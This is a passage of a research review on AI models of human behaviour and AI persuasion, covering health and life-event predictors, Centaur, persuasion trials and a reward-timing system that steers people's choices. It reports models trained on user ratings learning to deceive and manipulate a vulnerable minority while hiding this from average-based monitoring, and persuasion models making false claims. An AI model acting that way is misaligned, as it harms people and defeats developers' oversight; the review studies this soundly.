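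Predicting exactly what will happen to one person is much harder. Shmatko and colleagues used the model to generate a future from age 60 for each of more than 63,000 people, then compared these futures with what happened. In the first year, 17 percent of the generated diagnoses were correct, against 12 to 13 percent for predictions from age and sex alone. Twenty years later, the model's figure was below 14 percent. Yet across the whole group, the generated futures contained about the right number of cases of each disease at ages 70 to 75, so a model, like group data, can be accurate about a population while predicting little about any one member.

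Shmatko and colleagues gave the model smoking, drinking and body mass as inputs but deliberately did not train it to predict them. It can use a woman's smoking to adjust her risk of lung disease, but it does not predict whether she will quit. However, it does predict some behavior that doctors record as a diagnosis, because its diagnoses include mental disorders, which in the international classification cover disorders caused by alcohol and tobacco.

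Delphi-2M also worked on data from 1.9 million Danes without retraining. Its average AUC there was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the equivalent British test. The Danish registers had no data on smoking, drinking or body mass, so the model used only diagnoses, age and sex.

Some of what the model learned reflects how the records were collected. UK Biobank combined hospital files, family doctors' records and the volunteers' own reports, and many histories lacked at least one of these sources. Hospitals make 93 percent of septicemia diagnoses, and the model predicts septicemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. People who have been in the hospital are often sicker, but part of the difference arises only because the study had their hospital files. The volunteers were also richer and better educated than the average Briton, and all of them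 had lived long enough to join, which distorts the model's estimates of mortality.

Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the model's patterns as causes that someone could use to change a person's health. One reason is that the influence of one disease on another often looks about equally strong in both directions, as it would if the model had mainly learned which diagnoses occur together. If a user changed "smoker" to "never smoked" in someone's history, any change in the predicted risks would reflect a comparison with people who never smoked. It wouldn't show what happens to smokers who quit or how to get them to quit.

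In another test, Shmatko and colleagues trained a second model entirely on synthetic histories generated by Delphi-2M. When tested on real people, the second model had an average AUC of 0.74, close to the original's. Developers who want to withhold individual-level records from an AI would therefore also have to consider synthetic records, which can contain nearly the same patterns as real ones.

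### Personality from job and hospital records

Two years before Delphi-2M, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) described a model called life2vec in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. They used Danish national registers, which cover about six million people, and selected 3.25 million residents aged 25 to 65. They then turned eight years of each person's jobs, income, places of residence and hospital visits into a string of artificial sentences.

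At first the model only learned how these sentences fit together. Savcisens and colleagues trained it to fill in hidden words and to detect when events had been swapped out of order. The words for the 100 levels of income started out as arbitrary labels, but by the end of this training the model had arranged all 100 in the right order.

They then trained it to predict which people would die in the next four years, leaving out the oldest people because their deaths are easier to predict. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, corrected for people whose outcomes were unknown, was 0.41, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11 percent better than the alternatives, which included life tables and other neural networks.

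The registers show what people earn and when they go to the hospital, but not how they see themselves. To study personality, Savcisens and colleagues therefore took 9,794 people's answers to a personality questionnaire and trained life2vec to predict how strongly each person agreed with four statements about extraversion. One was "I'm often the one who speaks on behalf of the group", and the others were about being satisfied with oneself, liking sociable jobs and feeling cheerful. After allowing for chance, life2vec's predictions agreed with the real answers more closely than those of an older type of network on all four statements, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

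The questionnaire answers served as labels, the correct outputs that a model learns to reproduce. Without them, life2vec could have placed people with similar careers close together, but it couldn't have connected a career with personality traits such as speaking up in a group. But the labels came from only 0.3 percent as many people as the main dataset. If a survey asked ten thousand Danes whether they trust a solvent that barely smells, a similar model might estimate the answer for millions of others better than by guessing.

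Savcisens and colleagues describe life2vec as a research prototype, and the rules on Danish registry data forbid its use for automated decisions about individuals. Delphi-2M, which shares an author with life2vec (Laust Hvas Mortensen), is narrower in that it leaves out jobs, income and personality, but it predicts both events and their timing.

### Orbits without gravity

A model that predicts very well might seem bound to have discovered the mechanism behind its data. This is difficult to check for people, because nobody knows the full mechanism, but physicists do know it for planets. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions without knowing why they move that way. Isaac Newton later supplied the reason, a force of gravity

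F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

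They then gave it a little extra training on forces and examined how it filled in the rest. A model that already had something like Newton's law should need only a few examples. This one predicted the forces badly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that matched its output, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't contain distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities arrived at Newton's law for every sample.

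The test was slightly unfair because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly have learned about m₁ from the orbits. But the orbits do contain the distance, and the formulas got that wrong too.

Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Several models trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move about 90 percent of the time. When trained further to reconstruct the board, a model often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal next moves exactly right. It had recovered as much of the board as it needed for its original task. Similarly, a model trained to predict whether factory workers take off their respirators might not distinguish a worker who finds the respirator uncomfortable from one who doesn't know about the hazard, as long as both take it off.

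### Orbits with built-in assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied that the failure came largely from how Vafa and colleagues had set up their transformer. Liu's team made three changes to that setup.

Vafa and colleagues divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own label. The network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and after days of training it had learned only a rough map of the space. A model has to be able to measure distance to find a law that depends on it. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead.

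Ordinary coordinates let small errors pile up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model much more robust. It then predicted well but still hadn't learned Newton's law.

The last change limited how far back the model could look. Liu and colleagues then tested how accurately they could read various quantities from the network's internal activity. The table gives the approximate R² for each.

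| Past positions the model sees | Dimensions of the ellipse | Force of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it had 100 positions of the planet, but computed forces, as Newton did, when it had only two. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

The same kind of data can produce either model. The ellipse-fitter predicted better because a curve through many points is less sensitive to errors, so developers who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the model without the mechanism.

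A model that predicts a planet's motion by fitting an ellipse to its last 100 positions might do badly if something pushed the planet. Two steps after the push, 98 of the 100 positions would still lie on the old orbit, while a model that used only the last two would already be following the new one. Liu and colleagues didn't run this test, but they suspect that a model needs the mechanism to cope with situations far outside its training. For people, the equivalent of a push might be a new tax, a new label or a rumor.

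The comparison between planets and people is limited because psychologists have no agreed list of variables that make up the state of a mind, whereas Vafa and colleagues could check their model against the true state of each solar system. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must know what to look for to use their method of reading a network. They also picked two positions because they already knew Newton's law. The equivalent choice for people is unclear, but a short memory would probably be a bad one, since what someone does today can depend on a rumor they heard last month.

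Planets also don't learn from experience or hide anything, and a list of positions describes an orbit far more completely than a medical history describes a life. The orbit experiments therefore can't show whether a model trained on behavior would discover beliefs or desires. But they do show that accurate predictions are not enough to conclude that a model has discovered them.

### A model trained on choices

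Medical histories and job records contain few decisions. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 10.7 million decisions made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out as text. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses between two slot machines, sees what the chosen one pays, and chooses again.

Binz and colleagues then added new parameters to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, increasing the total by 0.15 percent. They trained the new parameters to predict what the participants chose and named the resulting model Centaur.

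They measured its accuracy by the probability it gave to each choice that a person actually made. For people who weren't in the training data, the average negative logarithm of that probability was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of

e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. Llama without the extra training reached 56 percent. Psychologists' own models, each designed for a particular kind of task, reached 57 percent, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. It also beat Llama when Binz and colleagues replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third option to a game that normally has two, and tried logic problems, which they had kept out of the training data.

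In a psychology experiment, the experimenter sets the odds, payoffs and wording, then records what the participant does next. Centaur was trained on these records, so it could learn how choices shift when someone changes the situation. Delphi-2M and life2vec had little opportunity to learn this. But Binz and colleagues didn't include information such as age, personality or social status, so Centaur can infer how participants differ only from the choices they have already made.

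### The dispute over Centaur

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the work, called it the first model to do all these kinds of tasks "just like a human subject."

Other researchers thought Centaur was nothing like a human mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that it lacks the mind's most basic limits and behaves wildly implausibly in simple tests. Science (2025) reports that critics found it could recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. These are serious faults in a model of people, and they could also hamper a manipulator, since an AI that relied on Centaur might expect shoppers to remember everything on a label.

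Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish between predicting someone's next choice from their real past choices and producing a whole series of choices without them. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the two swap after 50 rounds. A participant notices and switches once. A rule that always predicts the previous choice is right about this person in every round except the switch, but if the same rule plays the game itself, it never switches.

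Centaur showed some of this weakness. It predicted the choices in such a game well, but when it played on its own it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the losing machine to the end. The player it had to match was a simple simulated learner, not a person. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, and Centaur failed to reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored about as much as people in the same game and earned about as many points. The two teams used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

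Another criticism is that Centaur ignores the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised this possibility, and Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four experiments. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did. When they deleted everything except people's key presses, it still did better in two of the four. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, its predictions changed little. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat an answer or alternate.

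The order to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems. The text still contained the choices of real people who had never seen that order, so it was sensible to predict their next choices from their earlier ones. Centaur's predictions also got worse in every altered version, so it must have made some use of what Liu and Ding removed.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that even perfect predictions wouldn't make Centaur a model of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur would have learned that pattern as readily as the true one if it had been in the data. They describe the project as heading toward a unified model of behavior "sans cognition." *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar behavior can't establish similar thinking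 unless one assumes functionalism, roughly the view that what makes something a mind is what it does. It also argues that Centaur's developers assume functionalism without defending it.

The dispute matters a good deal on the judgment reading of "no human models", which would withhold a model of how people judge and decide. A developer who agreed with Orr and colleagues could argue that Centaur isn't such a model. On the steering reading, it matters more whether Centaur's predictions hold up when someone tries something new on people. If Centaur can predict which of two labels will sell more solvent, a manipulator can use the prediction whether or not Centaur has anything resembling a belief. Its failure at card sorting is therefore more reassuring on this reading than its lack of a mechanism.

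### Getting a theory out of Centaur

A model with no theory can still help researchers produce one. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, September 2026) reports using Centaur to discover theories of how people choose between two products. The team included people from both sides of the dispute, as Akshay Jagadish had worked on Centaur and Younes Strittmatter had worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues.

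The participant sees up to five ratings of each product, some more reliable than others. Jagadish and colleagues started with two well-known theories. In one, people look at the most reliable rating on which the products differ and ignore the rest. In the other, they choose the product that wins on more ratings. In each of 25 cycles, AI agents designed experiments in which competing theories predicted different choices, ran them on Centaur instead of on people, and rewrote whichever theory did worse.

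The best theory to come out of this combines familiar ideas. In it, people go through the ratings from most to least reliable and stop at one if the products differ enough on it relative to their differences on the other ratings. If no difference is large enough, they weigh all the ratings together. Jagadish and colleagues tested the theory on ten experiments with real people, which the agents hadn't used. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two original theories. Theories that the same system had found by experimenting on people had an error of 0.018, but they had the advantage of being tested on the same ten experiments they came from.

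Centaur was trained on people's choices, and the agents used it to arrive at an explicit cognitive model that also works for people. This is a problem for developers who want to withhold theories of how people decide while supplying records of their decisions. The cognitive model would also be useful to a dishonest seller, since it suggests which rating to inflate.

The agents already had some knowledge of psychology because they ran on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. Jagadish and colleagues credit the agents with keeping the search to plausible theories. An AI trained without any psychology texts would have found the task much harder. Jagadish and colleagues also expect the method to work less well when the experiments are unlike Centaur's training data or when the remaining theories predict nearly the same choices.

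### Data and architecture

Delphi-2M, life2vec and Centaur are all transformers, so the large differences in what they can predict must come mostly from their data and from what their developers trained them to do with it. The clearest comparison is between Llama and Centaur, which are nearly the same network. Training on people's choices raised the typical probability of a correct prediction from 56 percent for Llama to 64 percent for Centaur.

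Tests of other architectures support this. The older network that Savcisens and colleagues tried also picked up some signal about personality, and they attribute much of life2vec's versatility to the dataset. Shmatko and colleagues got similar results from several of the many network sizes and shapes they tried. About two million parameters was the best size for the amount of data they had, so a bigger model wouldn't have helped much.

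Architecture seems to have more influence on how a model organizes what it learns and how well that carries over to new situations. Changing the number of positions visible to a model led it to model forces instead of fitting ellipses. Vafa and colleagues also trained five types of network on a simple game in which a marker moves along a line. When the networks had to learn a new task, the transformer was consistently the worst at tracking the marker's position. Binz and colleagues made a smaller version of Centaur from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It did well on experiments similar to those in its training data but was less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

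The type of training data seems to determine what a model can predict about people. Delphi-2M can estimate who will get liver disease but not who will respond to a warning about it, because records of diagnoses contain almost nothing about warnings or how people responded to them. life2vec could predict answers to a questionnaire only after it was trained on some. Centaur can predict how changing the options affects a choice because the experiments in its training data varied the options.

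Besides experiments, Centaur's data included the enormous amount of human writing that Llama had already learned from. Before the extra training, Llama predicted people's choices almost as well as the psychologists' specialized models, at 56 percent against 57. If developers built a toxicology AI by training Llama on solvent data, it would start with a good deal of information about people, no matter how carefully they had removed information about behavior from the solvent data. To avoid that, they would have to train it from scratch on a narrow set of records, as Shmatko and colleagues did with Delphi-2M.

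## Experiments on influencing people with and without personal information

Researchers can test directly how much personal information helps an AI persuade people. They have it argue with people, give it personal details about only some of them, and measure how much each group changes its mind.

### Personal details in a very large trial

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments with 19 language models. They instructed each model to persuade the participant of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between participants' average rating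 after the conversation and the average rating of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues personalized the conversations in three ways. They put the participant's starting rating and written explanation of it into the model's instructions. They also trained models further on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. Finally, they used the same information to train a separate model that picked the most promising reply at each turn.

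Without personalization, a conversation moved people by 8.5 points. Personalization added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalization added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. So an AI that knew nothing about a participant in advance had about 95 percent of the effect of an AI that had personal information (8.5 / 8.93).

Other changes mattered more, though not all of them by much.

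| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding personal information | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |

The reward model is a form of post-training, meaning training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of the much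 larger GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations made no significant difference.

Using the reward model with commercial models increased persuasion little more than personalization did. The developers' own post-training seems to matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between them, so outsiders can't tell whether the later version had learned more about people or just produced more text.

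The reward model was trained on response data, which a developer could supply under the judgment reading of "no human models". This experiment suggests that such data help a persuader several times as much as a list of personal details does, at least when the persuader is a fairly weak model.

### Facts and psychological techniques

Each model also received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Several came from research on human persuasion, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which campaigners developed for long, sympathetic doorstep conversations. These two did worse than the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". The instruction to provide facts and evidence did best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

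Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the psychological techniques may work badly when an AI uses them, perhaps because people don't expect empathy from it. Even so, the result is a problem for the hope that an AI ignorant of people will be unpersuasive, because a domain-restricted AI has plenty of facts about its subject. A toxicology AI that could hold a conversation might produce 25 claims about solvent vapor in nine minutes without any model of its listener, though it would still need some idea of which claims people accept as reasons.

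Giving someone true and relevant facts is persuasion, not manipulation, but many of the models' claims weren't true. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up. It made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive, so they think the falsehoods are probably a byproduct of making so many claims. If so, the AI misled people without working out what any of them would believe.

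### When tailoring can help

Tailoring pays off only if different messages work on different people. Say that a campaign has two leaflets about solvent safety. Leaflet A moves half the public by 10 points and the other half by 8, while leaflet B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same leaflet moves people by 9 points on average, and sending each person the better one moves them by 10. The gain is

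average effect of each person's best message − effect of the best single message

which here is 1 point. If each leaflet moved its own half by 18 points and the other half not at all, tailoring would double the effect, from 9 to 18. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small gain as support for theories on which people respond to political messages in much the same way. It could also mean that the details they collected, or the models that used them, were poor guides to who responds to what.

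Even the unpersonalized conversations gave the AI individual information, because people say what they think when they argue, and the AI can adapt to it. Participants who only read a 200-word message offer a cleaner comparison, since the message couldn't adapt to them. Messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved these readers by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and conversations with the same models moved people by 2.9 and 3.6 points more. A fixed text therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. The remaining third is a generous estimate of what the AI gained from what participants said, since a conversation also has room for more facts.

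### GPT-4 in a debate

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see six details about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. There were 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition on a five-point scale before and after.

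The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher with personalized GPT-4 than with an ordinary human opponent. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in

1.81 / (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64 percent

of comparisons. People have often quoted the 81 percent as the benefit of personal information, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, from October 2026, still does (its account puts the gain at 81.2 percent over a persuader without personal data). But that figure compares an AI that had the details with humans who didn't. GPT-4 without the details had odds 22 percent higher than the humans, so the details themselves account for a ratio of about 1.81 / 1.22, or 49 percent higher odds.

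Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* saying that they had miscalculated. The P value is 0.07 instead of 0.04, and the confidence interval runs from 3 percent lower odds to 128 percent higher. If half of the people who debate plain GPT-4 end up above some level of agreement, the share among people who debate GPT-4 with access to their personal details could be anything from 49 to 69 percent. Salvi and colleagues concede in the correction that this comparison alone can't establish any added advantage from personalization.

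The two experiments therefore conflict much less than their headline results suggest. With 150 debates per condition, Salvi and colleagues were unlikely to detect an effect as small as the one in the British trial, and their interval doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

There may also be a real difference. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, while the models in the British trial could present many facts. Knowing that its opponent is a retired teacher might help an AI choose an argument when it has room for only two sentences, but might matter less when it has room for 20 arguments and can use them all. This is a guess, but it fits the transcripts. Personal details barely changed GPT-4's style, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the details changed which issues it raised.

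Personal information did not detectably help human debaters. Their odds of persuading someone were 16 percent lower with it than without it, a difference well within chance. They had only a few minutes to read and use the information, so this isn't much evidence about what people could do with more time.

### Trials in 2026

Other studies of personalization have had mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to readers' psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, across studies with 1,788 people in total. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalized appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both studies, so a persuader with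 unreliable information about individuals may do better to ignore it.

Little research compares attempts to influence people with and without personal information. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting and criticizes the focus of most experiments on public policy and Western participants. A literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that an AI's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much donors trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave.

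In the most striking new result, AI persuaded people more than human experts did, without needing to understand people better than the experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models instructed to provide information with human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

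Some of the debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

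Champion debaters presumably understand people at least as well as a language model does, so the AI's lead seems to have come from saying more. Its knowledge of people may still have mattered, because a system that knew none of what the debaters know about audiences might have lost badly with arguments of the same length.

These effects also extend beyond on-screen ratings to behavior. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

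*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a specialist AI. It gave 407 people a fictional scenario about which they had no previous opinions, and an AI assistant argued against what experts recommended. The results suggest that people are more willing to follow the assistant than an expert, even when it has no information about them. If people defer to a toxicology AI because it sounds competent, it would gain influence without doing anything to acquire it.

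### What these trials left in place

Every AI in these persuasion trials had been trained on a very large amount of human writing, including novels, arguments, advertisements and psychology textbooks. The researchers varied what information the AI had about the person it was trying to persuade, but none tested an AI that lacked general knowledge of people.

| | With personal details | Without personal details |
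|---|---|---|
| With general psychology | Tested | Tested |
| Without general psychology | Not tested | Not tested |

The 0.43-point figure therefore measures how much a few personal details add to the persuasiveness of an AI that already contains a great deal of general information about people, not how persuasive the AI would be without that general information. The British trial, for example, used two Llama 3.1 models, and Llama 3.1 could already predict people's choices fairly well before Binz and colleagues turned it into Centaur.

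Comparing models of different sizes is a very rough substitute for the missing test. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, the persuasive effect grew by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Smaller models presumably know less psychology, but they also know fewer facts and write worse, so we can't tell which of these differences makes them less persuasive. A proper test would need a model that writes fluently but has learned nothing about people, and it's hard to see how one could be trained, since learning to write from human text also teaches a model about people.

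### Steering choices without a theory

Simple choice experiments avoid this problem because the AI doesn't need language. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that learned to steer people using only records of their choices.

In the main task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two squares on a screen and sees a smiley face if the choice earns a reward and a sad face if it doesn't. Before each choice, the system determines whether each square carries a reward. Its goal is to make the participant prefer one square, the target. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it can't just assign rewards to the target more often.

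Dezfouli and colleagues began with the choices of 484 people who had played a version of the game without the steering system. They trained a neural network, the learner model, to predict each person's next choice from their previous choices and rewards. Training the steering system directly on people would have taken far too long, so they had it play repeatedly against the learner model, and it earned a point whenever the simulated player picked the target.

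Finally, they tested the trained system on 157 new participants, who chose the target 70 percent of the time on average. An even split would have been 50 percent. The simulated players had chosen the target 76 percent of the time.

The system worked mainly by timing the rewards. It put rewards on the target when the participant was likely to choose it and used up the other square's rewards when the participant was unlikely to see them. Suppose it places all 25 of the target's rewards on rounds when the participant has an 80 percent chance of choosing the target, and all 25 of the other square's on rounds when the participant has a 20 percent chance of choosing that square. The participant will then see about 20 rewards from the target and 5 from the other square, so the target will seem four times as rewarding even though both squares had the same number of rewards.

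This is close to manipulation in the ordinary sense, since it's covert and works by giving people a misleading sample of experience. But the stakes were tiny, and persuading someone to prefer a square is very different from persuading a toxicologist that a solvent is safe. Dezfouli and colleagues also steered people in a test of self-control and in a social exchange game, where one version of the system pushed players toward a fair outcome.

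### What the steering system knew

The learner model had no built-in theory of how people learn. *Models that learn how humans learn*, an earlier paper on the same kind of network, stresses that the network makes minimal assumptions about how people learn and still predicted choices better than the baseline models.

A test on simulated players shows how little the missing theory mattered. Dezfouli and colleagues generated choices with a standard rule called Q-learning, in which a player keeps a running value Q for each option and updates it after every reward r:

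new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

With α at 0.2, an option's value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a reward of 1 and falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after a reward of 0. The system was given only the choices and rewards, not this rule. It still got these players to choose the target 73 percent of the time, about as often as earlier researchers had managed when they knew the rule.

The system did have the order of events. A table of rates for the same 484 people might show that they chose the left square about half the time, which is useless for steering their choices. The records, by contrast, show what each person did immediately after a reward or a disappointment, so they are both individual-level data and response data.

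A better table could recover some of this. Suppose it shows that people repeat a choice 90 percent of the time after a reward and 60 percent of the time after none. Both numbers are aggregate behavioral statistics. If the target always pays and the other square never does, the share T of choices that go to the target settles where switches in the two directions balance:

0.1 × T = 0.4 × (1 − T)

which gives T = 0.8. Two percentages are enough to predict that this crude scheme will steer people to the target four times out of five. Dezfouli and colleagues' limit of 25 rewards per square would rule the scheme out, and under that limit the system has to time its rewards well, which is where a detailed record of choices earns its keep.

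The system that steered people in the two-square task also tracked each participant's choices as they made them. Dezfouli and colleagues describe an open-loop version, which learns from simulated players and then sets its rewards without using the real participant's choices. Building the learner model for an open-loop system requires individual-level records, but once the system is in use, it relies only on what people generally do.

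### Follow-ups to the choice experiment

A public competition later tested whether quantitative models work better for this purpose than qualitative principles from psychology. According to *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, academic teams used one or the other to design reward schedules that would bias choices as strongly as possible. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the winners, describes thousands of participants making 100 choices each. *Towards Choice Engineering* (2025) reports that the quantitative models won.

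This suggests that a precise account of one narrow habit can be more useful for steering people than a broad understanding of them. It doesn't show that systems with no theory work better, because quantitative models of learning are themselves theories of how people respond to reward.

Such an account can also be very small. *Attractor Inversion*, a newer analysis of two of these tasks, replaces the original networks with ones with only four internal units. It finds that the steering system changes the overall pattern that people's choices drift toward, rather than pushing each choice separately, and proposes an audit to detect reward schedules that do this.

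A limit on the detail of human models, like the one in Yudkowsky's proposal, would probably allow a network this small. The judgment reading has the same problem here as with Centaur, because it allows records of choices, and those records were enough to train a learner model that could be used to steer people.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

An AI can also learn to manipulate people because its training rewards it for pleasing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback equivalent to a thumbs-up from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme tactics, including manipulation and deception, to get better ratings.

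In some runs, only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

An invented example shows why training would favor this. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users are vulnerable. An honest answer earns a thumbs-up from 60 percent of users, while a manipulative answer earns one from 95 percent of vulnerable users but only 10 percent of the rest.

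| What the AI does | Thumbs-up from 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 117 |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable | 607 |

Targeting gains seven ratings per thousand. Training can still push a model toward targeting, but a developer who monitors the average would barely see a change.

In the persuasion trials, the average gain of 0.43 points from personal information could likewise consist of 21.5 points for 2 percent of people and nothing for the rest. There is no evidence that it does, but a small average gain doesn't rule out a large effect on some people.

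The models in this experiment presumably identified vulnerable users from what they wrote, using the general knowledge of psychology that any language model has. The users were also simulated, so their weaknesses were the ones Williams and Carroll had built in. There seems to be no published replication yet, with real or simulated users. The closest evidence from real people comes from the British trial, where a reward model trained on measured changes of opinion made open models markedly more persuasive, though that reward model was designed for persuasion from the start.

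### The ingredients of each experiment

The experiments gave their systems quite different things to work with.

| Experiment | General psychology | Personal details | Choice sequences | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Varied | No | Varied, from real people |
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes | Varied | No | No |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | No | No | Yes | From simulated players |
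| Williams and Carroll | Yes | Only what users revealed | No | From simulated users |

Personal details seem to matter least on average, so removing names, ages and diaries from a language model's data would do little to stop it from persuading people. General psychology might matter a great deal, but none of these experiments removed it from a system that had to use words. In a game with two squares, sequences of choices were enough to steer people without general psychology.

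All of these systems had information beyond rates and averages. Tests using only rates and averages come mostly from advertising and recommendation systems on live platforms, where companies act on whole populations at once.

Feedback is the hardest ingredient to keep out by choosing data carefully. Even a toxicology AI trained from scratch on chemistry and closed-window rates would start collecting data on how regulators respond if its developers rewarded it for reports that regulators approved.

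## Influence by population regularities in deployed systems

Governments and internet companies try to influence millions of people at a time, and some of their methods need no information about any individual. The simplest is the nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or greatly changing what it costs. For example, a web shop could add gloves to every order of paint stripper and let customers remove them. This default works because people often leave things as they find them. The shop doesn't need to know which customers will keep the gloves, or why. It could use the same tendency to sell them an overpriced warranty.

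### What nudges achieve at scale

By 2017 governments around the world had more than 200 teams, often called nudge units, that applied behavioral science to public services. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 126 randomized trials by two of the largest American units with nudge trials from academic journals. The units' trials covered 23 million people and mostly used letters and emails. One letter encouraged members of the military to rejoin a retirement savings plan, and a city's postcard encouraged residents to fix up their homes. An earlier working paper (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) gives the details.

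| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
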